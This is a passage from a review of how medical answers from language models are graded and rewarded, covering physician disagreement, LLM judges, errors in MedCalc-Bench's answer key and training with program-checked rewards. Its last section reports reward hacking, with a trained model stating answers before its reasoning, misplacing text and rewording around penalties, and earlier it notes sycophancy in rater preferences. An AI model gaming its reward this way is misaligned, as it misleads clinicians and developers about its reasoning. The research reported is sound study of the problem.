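| Chinese rubrics by Zheng and colleagues | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.74 and 0.78 (GPT-5.1, against two groups) |

The two columns in the Japanese row measure different things, so they don't show that models grade better than doctors. Hisada and colleagues compared the model judges with verdicts that their team had settled after reviewing disagreements, but compared the physicians only with each other. If two physicians each matched the settled verdict 86 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree with each other only 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), which is almost exactly the observed rate. The physicians may therefore have been about as accurate as the best judge.

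These disagreements carried over into the total scores. When two Japanese physicians graded the same answer on about 13 criteria, their total scores differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. A benchmark averages such errors over many answers, but in training each answer's score directly affects the update.

OpenAI's validation also leaves most of HealthBench untested, because it covered only the consensus criteria. These made up only 15 per cent of the criteria in the part of HealthBench that Agnoli and colleagues used. Agreement was higher, but far from complete, on the Japanese and Chinese rubrics, which consist largely of concrete criteria, each written for one patient.

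Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians, 135 in all, grade the same answers from 11 models, giving 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The groups agreed most on DeepSeek V3.2's answers and least on Kimi K2.5's, which more often seemed plausible overall but left an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan implicit. Agreement may therefore shift as a model's answers change during training.

A model can also achieve a respectable macro-F1 and still differ from physicians in strictness. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9 per cent of the Chinese criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0 and 54.3 per cent as met. Most of its errors relative to the physicians were therefore false negatives. A much smaller model, Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, did better after the team trained it on physicians' verdicts, with a macro-F1 of 0.84 against one group and 0.81 against the other.

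Good agreement on one type of criterion also does not guarantee good agreement on another. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, GPT-5's chance-corrected agreement with physicians was 0.92 on content that an answer should avoid but 0.77 on content that it should include. Most answers probably contain none of the content to avoid, so those criteria are easy to grade. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion. It cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges into a jury helped little.

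### Why physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 physician verdicts that OpenAI had collected. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and nearly all cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases. If each physician had said "met" at random 77 per cent of the time, they would have disagreed on about 35 per cent, so they agreed more often than they would have by chance, but not by a wide margin.

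The researchers coded each verdict as 1 or 0 and split the variance into three parts:

| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else, specific to the case | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The first row means that few physicians were consistently lenient or harsh. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer gains little by looking for bad graders.

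Borgohain and Mariathas treat the last row as noise from chance and reactions to particular cases, but it must also include differences between answers that physicians agree on, such as when one answer clearly tells a patient to call an ambulance and another clearly doesn't. The disagreement rate can be used to roughly separate these differences from the noise. If two verdicts differ in 22 per cent of pairs, the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. On this estimate, about three fifths of the variance comes from physicians judging the same thing differently, and most of the rest reflects real differences between answers and criteria.

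The choice among the 34 criteria also explained little of the variation in disagreement, between 3.6 and 6.9 per cent depending on the statistical model. But all 34 are of a similar kind, and three language models classified about 70 per cent of HealthBench's wording in them as calling for a value judgement. The result therefore provides little evidence about criteria that name a drug and a dose.

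Missing information made a clearer difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across the labels:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
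| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of disagreement, here 28 to 72 against 13.2 to 86.8. Surprisingly, genuine ambiguity had no effect, probably because physicians who favour different treatments can still agree that an answer should admit the evidence is divided. Missing facts more easily lead to disagreement. If a patient asks about ibuprofen without listing her other medicines, one physician may assume she takes no anticoagulant and accept a short reassurance, while another may fail the same answer for not asking what else she takes.

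Rubric writers might reduce some disagreement by adding the missing facts to the prompt, or by stating in the criterion whether the answer must ask for them. Most disagreement would remain, because the labels explain only 3.4 per cent of its variation. The comparison is also observational, and conversations with missing facts may be harder to grade for other reasons. Nobody has yet added the facts to the same conversations and had physicians grade them again.

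No physician in the dataset graded the same case twice, so the data don't show whether a disagreement reflects a stable difference of opinion or a lapse of attention. Lapses could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. Taking the majority verdict of several physicians would reduce disagreement caused by lapses, but where physicians have settled differences of opinion, it would only determine which opinion the model learns.

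The study is weakly reassuring about training. Features of the text, such as its length, predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance, and numerical representations of its meaning did no better than chance. The disagreement therefore looks more like random error, which slows learning, than a flaw that a policy could easily exploit. But the researchers were predicting where physicians disagree, and a policy can be rewarded for anything that a single judge wrongly accepts.

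### Overall preferences, expert and lay

Agreement is also modest when people rate answers without a detailed rubric. Borgohain and Mariathas cite MedHELM, a medical benchmark in which clinicians rated answers on a points scale with an intraclass correlation of 0.43. This means that roughly 43 per cent of the variation in ratings came from the answers and the rest from the raters. A jury of LLM judges reached 0.47. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed on about 73 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These studies used different answers, graders and statistics from the rubric studies, so comparing them cannot show which method is more consistent.

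The larger concern with overall preferences is that they may reward qualities other than good medicine. In a 2023 study, Ayers and colleagues had health professionals compare replies from volunteer physicians and ChatGPT to 195 patient questions from a public Reddit forum. The professionals preferred ChatGPT in 79 per cent of evaluations and rated its replies as empathetic far more often. Its replies were also about four times as long, and the evaluators did not score accuracy separately, so the study cannot show how much of the preference was for better medicine and how much was for length and warmth.

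How much time physicians have also affects such comparisons. *MedRealMM* gave physicians ample time and access to reference works, and found that their usual online replies fell well short of the best they could do. A preference for a model's answers over a hurried volunteer's is therefore weak evidence that the model's answers match careful medical advice.

Lay readers also often cannot recognise an error. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, had 300 participants evaluate answers from doctors on an online health platform and from a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the model's accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and its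 inaccurate answers about the same as the doctors'. The ratings seem to carry some information about accuracy, since the model's inaccurate answers scored lower than its accurate ones. But a reward model trained on these ratings would score a doctor's answer and an inaccurate model answer about equally.

People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose in a general dataset. They also found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer endorsing a misconception to a correct one. A patient who has decided that she needs antibiotics may rate a doctor's refusal poorly for the same reason. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable.

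Using physicians as raters reduces undetected errors, but style still influences their ratings. It can influence rubric scores too. HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, adjusts scores for length because, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains, length can influence automated grading. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, even if a patient would struggle to find the important sentence in it.

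### Checklists and global ratings for human students

Medical schools have compared the same two approaches for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move between stations and perform a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. Examiners score them on a checklist of actions, a global rating of the whole performance, or both. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, a Saudi study of these exams, describes the usual trade-off. A checklist is more objective because experts agree on its items in advance, but it often fails to show why a student did badly. A global rating can take in the whole performance but leaves more room for examiner bias.

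The best-known evidence against checklists is a 1999 experiment by Hodges and colleagues. They had 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family physicians interview standardised patients, and an examiner scored each interview with both a checklist and a global rating. The experienced physicians received the highest global ratings and the lowest checklist scores. The usual explanation is that experts ask fewer and better-chosen questions, while the checklist gives credit for every question asked. A year earlier, Regehr and colleagues had found that experts' global ratings were more reliable across stations than checklists and better distinguished levels of training.

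*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared a checklist with a global rating on 144 people taking a certified emergency care course. The checklist had poor reliability, and its scores correlated only weakly with the global rating (0.19). Scores on a separate knowledge test correlated with the global rating (0.27) but not significantly with the checklist (0.14). Both correlations with the test are low, and with 142 test results the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

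Other studies report better results for checklists. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on ultrasound scanning of the heart. Both formats separated novices from experts, but the checklist was more reliable. Its items had five grades instead of the usual yes or no, which may explain its reliability. However, all the physicians scanned the same healthy person, so the test did not require them to adapt to an unusual patient. In a 2015 review of simulation-based tests, Ilgen and colleagues found that raters agreed about equally well on checklists and global ratings, but global ratings were more consistent across stations. The evidence against checklists therefore mainly concerns yes-or-no items that reward thoroughness, which most rubrics for language models also use.

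Those rubrics show signs of the same effect. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to write answers to 285 of their cases and had other physicians grade them. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34 per cent. The 11 language models met between 40 and 52 per cent on the full set, even though they were scored by GPT-5.1, the stricter grader. The models may have given better advice, but busy doctors also leave out what they think a patient does not need, and with 30 equally weighted criteria each omission counts as a fault. Most of the participating physicians were residents, so the 34 per cent figure does not show how senior specialists would score.

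The comparison with examinations has limits. A global rating is an expert's mark for one performance, whereas a reward model learns from choices between answers, often made by people without medical training. The findings in favour of global ratings therefore support expert judgement, not preference-based grading in general. Students also see only a few stations and never learn the checklist item by item, while a policy may receive many thousands of scores and can adapt to whatever the rubric rewards. Finally, a physician who skips a question may already know the answer, but when a written reply omits a warning, the patient does not receive it.

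*Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators, notes that performance on one task does not predict performance on another. Examiners therefore use many stations. This result does carry over well to language models, so a high score on one set of prompts is poor evidence of how a model will perform with other kinds of patient, even if the graders agreed closely.

### When graders agree and are wrong

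High agreement shows that graders apply a standard in the same way, but the standard may be wrong. Hisada and colleagues machine-translated a HealthBench conversation about chest pain from Brazilian Portuguese for Japanese users and collected 54 answers from 18 models. The translated rubric gave 9 points for telling the patient to call a Brazilian emergency number, and none of the answers earned them. When physicians replaced that number with 119, the Japanese one, 48 answers earned the points. Two judges applying the translated criterion could therefore agree perfectly and still withhold points from every answer that gave the correct number.

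Some criteria were already wrong before translation. The team found one rubric that both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication, and another that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objects more broadly that HealthBench does not link its criteria and weights to the strength of the medical evidence.

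Models can also make the same mistake. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, gave 16 AI systems the hospital records of a patient with liver cirrhosis who had become confused, and asked whether the records established the cause. The records did not, because nobody had sampled the patient's abdominal fluid to check for infection, the most dangerous possibility. Thirteen systems still gave a definite verdict. Twelve of them answered "yes", some with full confidence, so a majority vote would have been wrong.

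These systems investigated records rather than grading answers, but a jury of LLM judges could fail in the same way if its members overlook the same things. Asking the same model again is no safeguard either, since the systems mostly repeated their own errors over three attempts at each of the benchmark's 750 cases.

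## Audits of medical rules and reference answers

A program that compares answers with a key is consistent, so if the key is wrong, it rejects the correct answer every time. The best-studied medical keys are those in MedCalc-Bench, a collection of clinical calculations that developers use to test and train models. Auditors have found that it contains misread patient data, faulty scripts and questions with no answer.

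### How MedCalc-Bench gets its reference answers

Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedCalc-Bench*, paired 55 popular clinical calculators, such as the CHA2DS2-VASc stroke score, with patient cases from published medical papers. This gave them 10,053 training questions and 1,047 test questions. They produced the reference answers in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 matched each case to a suitable calculator.
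2. GPT-4 extracted the values that the calculator needs, such as age and laboratory results.
3. A Python script, one for each calculator, turned those values into an answer.

In one test question, an 87-year-old man weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL. The Cockcroft–Gault formula uses creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, to estimate kidney function. For this man it gives (140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 25.2 millilitres per minute. The grading program accepts any number within 5 per cent of the reference answer, here from 24.0 to 26.5. A stroke score has to match exactly, because it is a whole number below 20 and 5 per cent of it is less than one point.

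The tolerance allows for rounding, but it also lets some real errors through. A model that misread the man's age as 85 would answer 26.2 and get full credit.

The abstract of *MedCalc-Bench* describes the test questions as manually reviewed, but that review missed many errors.

### The Stanford audit

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) re-examined the test answers at Stanford. A language model screened every question, and the team's physicians reviewed only the most disputed ones.

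In the first phase, the team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each question, its reference answer, the values GPT-4 had extracted, a description of the calculation and access to web search. They ran it five times on each question and flagged the reference answer if at least four runs marked it wrong. This process flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers (26.6 per cent), spread over 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician checked seven of the flagged answers and found all seven wrong.

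In the second phase, Gemini worked out each answer from the patient's notes and the question alone. It could look up the scoring rule, run code, and reply "unknown" if the notes lacked a value it needed. The team again used five runs and usually kept an answer only if four agreed, which gave new answers to 887 questions. The new answer differed from the original by more than 5 per cent in 220 cases and was "unknown" in another 66. Those 286 cases make up 27.3 per cent of the test set.

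In the third phase, three physicians on the team answered 50 of the 286 questions, chosen from those where the original and recomputed answers disagreed most. One physician worked on each question without seeing either answer. The physician's answer matched the recomputed answer in 37 cases and the original answer in 10.

Ye and colleagues call 27 per cent a minimum, because it counts the 160 questions without a new answer as correctly labelled. But it counts every flagged answer as wrong, although the physicians agreed with the original in 10 of the 50 cases they checked. The first two phases gave almost the same error rate, but this is weak confirmation because both used the same model.

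The physicians' results also have limits. The team picked the 50 cases because the answers disagreed, so the original answers' score of 10 out of 50 is weak evidence about the rest of the test set. The comparison was also lenient, because it counted an answer one point off as a match for whole-number scores below 20, although the benchmark's program would reject it. Even by this standard, the recomputed answers were wrong in 13 of the 50 cases.

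Ye and colleagues estimate that errors in the original answers still caused grading to understate the accuracy of leading models of early 2026 by 16 to 23 percentage points.

### Training on wrong answers

Several attempts to train models on medical calculators have used the same reference answers to compute rewards. To measure the harm of training on the original answers, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions. Each response earned 0.9 for matching the reference answer and 0.1 for a readable format. One copy was scored against the original answers and the other against the recomputed ones. Everything else was identical, including question order.

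| Test questions | Graded against | Trained on original answers | Trained on recomputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 contested cases | Physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 test cases | Recomputed answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | Its own key | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified, a later revision | Its own key | 62.3% | 64.2% |

The second row covers far more questions than the first, but Gemini produced both the key for that test and the key that trained the better model. Some of the nearly nine-point gain could therefore come from learning Gemini's choices, such as which of two versions of a formula to use. The physicians' answers in the first row are a more independent standard, and the gain there was larger, but it amounts to only about seven questions out of 50, and all 50 were chosen because the two keys disagreed. The team reports a 95 per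 cent interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points for this gain, which is too narrow for so few questions and seems to reflect only variation over the last part of training.

Much of the gain may come from learning when to reply "unknown". The original key always contains a number, so the first copy was never rewarded for that reply. But "unknown" is the recomputed answer to 66 of the 887 test questions (7.4 per cent), and a model that always gives a number gets all 66 wrong.

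The model trained on recomputed answers scored only 0.2 to 1.9 points higher on the related tests in the last two rows and on one other revision of MedCalc-Bench, depending on the test and how the team sampled answers. Correcting the answer key therefore improved performance on the trained task without harming it on the others, at least in this one small model.

The loss was also smaller than the share of wrong answers in the key. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning tolerates some noise, which fits the theory that random errors mostly slow learning. A policy is unlikely to reproduce GPT-4's misreading of one patient's notes, so it rarely gets rewarded for the same mistake. But if a script makes the same error for every patient, the policy can learn that error as part of the rule.

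### Correct totals from faulty steps

Checking only the final answer doesn't show how the model reached it, even when the key is correct. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) used an LLM judge to grade the intermediate steps as well: the choice of formula, the values taken from the notes and the arithmetic. Krohn-Grimberghe's compilation of published results in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) lists GPT-4o's accuracy under this method as 43.6 per cent, down from 62.7 per cent.

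GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither figure describes current models. The drop still shows a weakness in checking only the final number. If both figures cover the same questions, about three in ten of the answers that passed that check failed at least one step. Like the lucky answer about stroke risk, they would earn full reward in training based on that check.

The judge may have caused some of those failures by rejecting a valid method that differed from the expected one. A stepwise check also needs a reference value for every step. Wang and colleagues recommended removing 10.3 per cent of the test questions after a clinician review, but according to Ye and colleagues, Wang's group treated the other original answers as valid. If GPT-4 had misread a laboratory value in one of the questions that remained, the stepwise check would penalise a model for reading it correctly.

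### How medical rules are incomplete

Some questions have no answer because the notes lack a necessary value. In one test case, a man with diabetes had dangerously acidic blood (pH 6.95), and the question asked for his albumin-corrected anion gap, an estimate of acids in the blood that routine tests don't measure directly, adjusted for the protein albumin. Without the adjustment, his gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is far above normal. His notes gave no albumin level, but GPT-4 mistook his haemoglobin level of 17.1 g/dL for albumin, although an albumin level that high is physiologically impossible. The usual correction adds 2.5 for every g/dL of albumin below 4, so the mistaken value subtracted 32.75 and made the reference answer −2.75. Scoring against that answer would give full credit to a model that made the same mistake and none to a model that said the gap could not be calculated.

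In other questions, every value is present but the rule doesn't apply to the patient. One woman with liver tumours had a severely low blood glucose of 33 mg/dL, but the question asked for her sodium level corrected for *high* glucose. High glucose draws water into the blood and dilutes the sodium, so doctors adjust the measured level upwards. The script applied the correction anyway and lowered her sodium from 141 to 139.4. *MedMCP-Calc*, by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, addresses part of this problem with 118 test scenarios that include choosing a suitable calculator.

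A second disease can also override a score. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline on atrial fibrillation recommends an anticoagulant, regardless of stroke score, for every patient who also has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy or cardiac amyloidosis, two diseases of the heart muscle. A program that chose treatment from the score alone would mark an answer recommending the anticoagulant wrong if such a patient had a low score.

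Rules also change. The same European guideline drops the point for female sex from the stroke score, so the 76-year-old woman with hypertension and diabetes now scores 4 instead of 5. She should still receive an anticoagulant, but exact match against the new key would reverse two of the earlier verdicts. It would fail the careful answer, which correctly reached 5 under the old rule, and pass the miscounted one, which reached 4 by giving her one point too few for age and adding a point for sex that no longer counts.

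Guidelines in force at the same time can also conflict. The 2023 American guideline still uses the score with the point for sex, so 4 and 5 are both defensible answers for this patient. An answer key with only one number would count the other as wrong, and the question "What is her stroke score?" does not specify which guideline to follow.

The right answer to a dose calculation can depend on where the patient lives. Doctors convert opioid doses into equivalent doses of morphine to judge the risk of overdose. For methadone doses above 60 mg a day, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to set the conversion factor at 12. Its current guideline sets it at 4.7 and warns that the conversion becomes unreliable at high doses. Ye and colleagues found that documents from Maryland and Utah still reflected the older conversion factors. A patient taking 80 mg of methadone a day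 would have a morphine equivalent of 960 mg under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one.

The physicians in the Stanford audit also found many questions that did not specify when to calculate the score. A case report may follow a patient for weeks, and a severity score on admission can differ greatly from one at discharge.

Finally, a script may not follow the published rule. Ye and colleagues found one that counted the same finding twice on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, which made patients seem more alert than they were. Krohn-Grimberghe reviewed all 55 scripts and reported more than 20 errors. In one, a misspelt variable name, "liver_diease", removed the points for liver disease from every patient's score on an index of chronic illness. In another, mismatched names kept patients from getting any points for chronic disease on APACHE-II, a score for illness severity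 in intensive care.

His list needs checking too. He worked alone with language models, and some of his corrections replace one published version of a score with a newer one. At least one correction is doubtful. CURB-65, a severity score for pneumonia, gives a point for high urea in the blood. The old script gave the point above 19 mg/dL, and he raised the threshold to 20. The original study used 7 mmol/L, about 19.6 mg/dL, so a patient at exactly 20 should get the point, but the corrected script no longer gives it.

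### Remedies and their cost in physician time

Ye and colleagues argue that a benchmark should be a living document, with regular audits, recorded versions and "unknown" as a possible answer. Of these, regular audits require the most physician time. The team doesn't report how many hours the 50 cases took, but says having physicians answer the rest of the test set would have required roughly ten times the clinician time it had. At an assumed 15 minutes a question, 50 cases would take about 12 hours, the whole test set about 260 and the training set about 2,500. A second opinion on each case would double these figures.

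Screening by a language model reduces this cost, but physicians then review only the answers it disputes. If GPT-4 and Gemini misread a rule in the same way, their answers agree and no physician reviews them. Running Gemini five times doesn't help much because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the runs can share a bias. Having physicians also review a random sample of undisputed answers would show how often the screening misses such errors.

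Recording versions takes less of physicians' time. If developers store the extracted values separately from the scoring script, they can remove the point for sex from the script and recompute every stroke score without anyone rereading the notes. Adding a new risk factor takes more work, because someone has to check each patient's notes for it.

Test results also need the benchmark's version number. MedCalc-Bench has released revisions since November 2025, one of which replaced about 70 per cent of the test questions and annotations. Ye and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both versions, and it scored 62.6 per cent on the original and 80.5 per cent on the revision. Anthropic had reported 54.4 per cent without saying which version it used.

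Developers can also include the rule in the prompt, so that the model and the answer key use the same version. When Krohn-Grimberghe did this, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9 to 81.5 per cent. Most of that gain probably came because the model no longer had to remember the formula, which suggests the benchmark had largely been testing memory. A physician would only have to check each calculator's rule once per revision, which is far less work than checking the answers for thousands of patients.

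Adding "unknown" to the key lets a program reward a model for recognising that a question has no answer. Someone still has to decide which questions those are, and Gemini and the physicians may disagree when a missing value is easy to guess. Adding the label doesn't train a model to admit uncertainty about answerable questions. If a wrong number and a needless "unknown" both score zero, guessing earns a higher expected score whenever the model's best number is more likely than "unknown" to match the key. To discourage such guesses, developers would have to score a wrong number below "unknown", and physicians would have to decide how much worse a wrong dose or risk score is than no answer.

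## Training experiments with answers a program can check

Licensing exams give medical researchers thousands of questions whose answer is a single letter. A program can check the letter without judging the rest of the response, so many medical experiments with program-checked rewards use these questions. Models trained this way answer many more exam questions correctly, but few of the experiments test whether the models also give patients better advice.

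### Rewards for the right letter

In *MED-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an early experiment of this kind at Microsoft Research. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that had only been pre-trained, on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. The training included no examples of medical reasoning. A response in the wrong format scored −1, a well-formatted response with the wrong letter scored 0, and one with the right letter scored 1.

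For comparison, the team trained the same model on the same questions by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the correct answer. The two versions did about equally well on 1,273 MedQA test questions. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that neither version had trained on, the reward-trained model was about 8 points more accurate, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. But the fine-tuned model had learned to give its answer letter immediately, while the reward-trained model could reason first, so the gap may come from the reasoning rather than the reward.

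In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method on larger models. They trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 19,178 questions from MedQA and from Indian medical entrance exams. They used GRPO with eight answers per question and a reward of 1 for the right letter and 0 otherwise. The table compares the smaller version of the resulting model, AlphaMed, with models of similar size that other groups trained in different ways. MedXpertQA is a harder test of specialist reasoning.

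| Model | Training | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Starting model | 58.7% | 13.0% |
| AlphaMed 8B | Program-checked letters | 76.2% | 22.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | Imitated reasoning, then a model-based verifier | 72.6% | 16.8% |
| UltraMedical 8B | Fine-tuning, then preference pairs | 75.7% | 17.4% |
| m1 7B | Imitated reasoning only | 75.8% | 19.8% |

HuatuoGPT-o1 is the best known of the rival models. Chen and colleagues first trained it to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o, then trained it with PPO, using a 3-billion-parameter language model to judge its answers. UltraMedical was trained on preference pairs supplied by stronger models, and m1 was trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

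AlphaMed scored highest on both tests, but its lead over UltraMedical and m1 on MedQA is half a point or less, which could easily be due to chance with 1,273 questions. Its lead on MedXpertQA is larger. The larger AlphaMed rose from 78.4 to 87.5 per cent on MedQA and from 21.3 to 32.6 per cent on MedXpertQA, ahead of the larger HuatuoGPT-o1 at 83.3 and 26.4. These results show that a very simple reward can match more elaborate training on exam questions, without the need to collect preferences or worked reasoning. The table cannot show that checking letters is a better method than learning from preferences, because the groups used different training data and some used different starting models.

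The source of the questions also affected accuracy. In smaller trials, Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,200 questions from one source at a time. Average accuracy over six tests was 59.0 per cent after training on MedQA, 57.4 after the Indian exams and 55.7 after PubMedQA. A program had generated the PubMedQA training questions and answers from research abstracts. Doubling the number of questions helped with the first two sources but not with PubMedQA. The team recommends question length as a rough guide to how much a model can learn from a source. However, they compared only three sources, and the link with length may arise because people wrote the questions in the two better ones.

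### Rewards for numbers and short answers

A program can also check calculations, provided that someone supplies correct values. Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, avoided the misread patient notes behind many of the errors in MedCalc-Bench by generating the patients themselves. Their program handles 709 calculation tasks and works in four steps:

1. It picks a formula or a scoring scale at random.
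2. It draws each input, such as weight or age band, at random from a permitted range.
3. It writes the inputs out as a short patient description and computes the answer.
4. It gives the model 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise, with a tolerance of 1 per cent for formulas.

Some prompts include the formula or scale, while others require the model to remember it. After training on these cases, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 25.4 to 40.8 per cent on the team's own test. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 13.1 to 15.6 per cent on the same test and from 9.7 to 11.5 per cent on MedCalc-Bench. Although people checked the test cases, they came from the same generator as the training cases, so the 32B model's gain mainly shows that it learned the task it practised. That task is also easier than a doctor's, because the description states each value plainly and the model doesn't have to find it in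 a long record.

Mao and colleagues also report that the smaller model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 16.7 to 20.0 per cent, and infer that medical training strengthened its general ability to calculate. But that model's training data included 17,000 mathematics problems, and the gain equals one more correct answer out of 30.

In *Med-U1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined several kinds of answer in one training run. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each kind of answer had its own check: a matching letter for multiple-choice questions, a permitted range or exact match for numbers and dates, and a comparison of words for short free-text answers. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, with a similar reward for format.

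| 7-billion-parameter model | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Med-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three multiple-choice tests | 28.8% | 32.9% | 37.8% |
| MedCalc-Bench | 22.7% | 43.3% | 57.6% |

Reinforcement learning improved on fine-tuning most in calculation, where the model must carry out a procedure rather than recall an answer. But MedCalc-Bench's original labels contain many errors, so the exact figures are doubtful. Fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning gave worse and less stable results on calculation than reinforcement learning alone.

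Free text was harder to score. The Med-U1 team first tried BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences developed for machine translation. When the reference was a full sentence ending in the ratio 6:1 and the model answered only "6:01", BLEU gave 0.01. The team then tried exact matching and ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Training on exact matching alone produced a lower exact-match score (61.8) than training on the average of exact matching and ROUGE-L (69.8). The team attributed the lower score to the model adapting too closely to a small set of short answers.

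*Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards* (Qiu, Ting and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler measure, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. One reference answer was "IV NS", so "Administer intravenous normal saline" scored zero although it means the same thing. Another reference misspelt the drug name penicillamine, so the correct spelling also scored zero. The measure can also reward dangerous answers. If the reference were "start apixaban", the answer "do not start apixaban" would score 0.5, while "begin anticoagulation" would score zero even though apixaban is an anticoagulant.

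Qiu and colleagues hoped that multiple-choice questions, with their clear rewards, would stabilize training on free-text answers. Qwen2.5-7B began with an average of 65.2 per cent on four exam tests. It reached 69.8 after training on 18,600 multiple-choice questions, 68.3 after 16,000 open questions and 72.4 after both together, but the combined set was nearly twice as large. When the team kept the total at 18,600 and rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones, the average fell to 66.5 with half rewritten and 63.1 with all rewritten. The advantage of mixing therefore probably came from having more questions. For the same questions, training on the multiple-choice format worked better, at least as measured by multiple-choice tests.

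### How the models gamed the checks

The Med-RLVR model learned to satisfy its reward without reasoning in the way its developers wanted. The prompt told it to reason in one marked section and answer in another, but the program checked only that the sections were present and that the letter was right. Zhang and colleagues describe how its behaviour changed during training:

1. The model ignored the required format.
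2. It adopted the format but wrote at length.
3. It kept the format and reasoned more briefly.
4. It began the reasoning section by announcing the answer, then justified it.
5. It moved the reasoning in front of the section meant for it and put only the answer inside.
6. It mostly returned to reasoning in the right place, but still gamed some questions.

This reward does not penalise the model for giving its answer before its reasoning, and with only a few options, a quick choice is fairly likely to be right. The explanation that follows may then only justify a guess, which makes it a poor guide for a clinician who wants to know why the model chose a drug. The team tried to penalise early answers, but the model began giving them in other wordings. Penalising wrong answer letters slightly lowered accuracy and led to more early answers.

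Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, designed penalties for both tricks. Their reward is

total = correctness − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × misplaced-text penalty

For the first penalty, a small language model scores how similar the reasoning section is to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". A score above a threshold sets the penalty, so a right answer with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The second penalty is a fixed amount for writing more than a set number of words before the reasoning section. The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested each on 200 questions from MedQA and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro.

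| Model and test | Accuracy, without and with penalties | Violations, without and with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, MedQA | 34%, 40% | 23%, 5% |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU-Pro | 19%, 19% | 45%, 20% |
| Llama 3.2, MedQA | 41%, 42% | 11%, 6% |
| Llama 3.2, MMLU-Pro | 20%, 15% | 32%, 36% |

Qwen's violations fell by more than chance could easily explain. Llama's changes each amount to ten questions or fewer, so they are weak evidence of an effect in either direction. The untrained Llama had the lowest violation rate of the three Llama versions on both tests, at 3 and 30 per cent.

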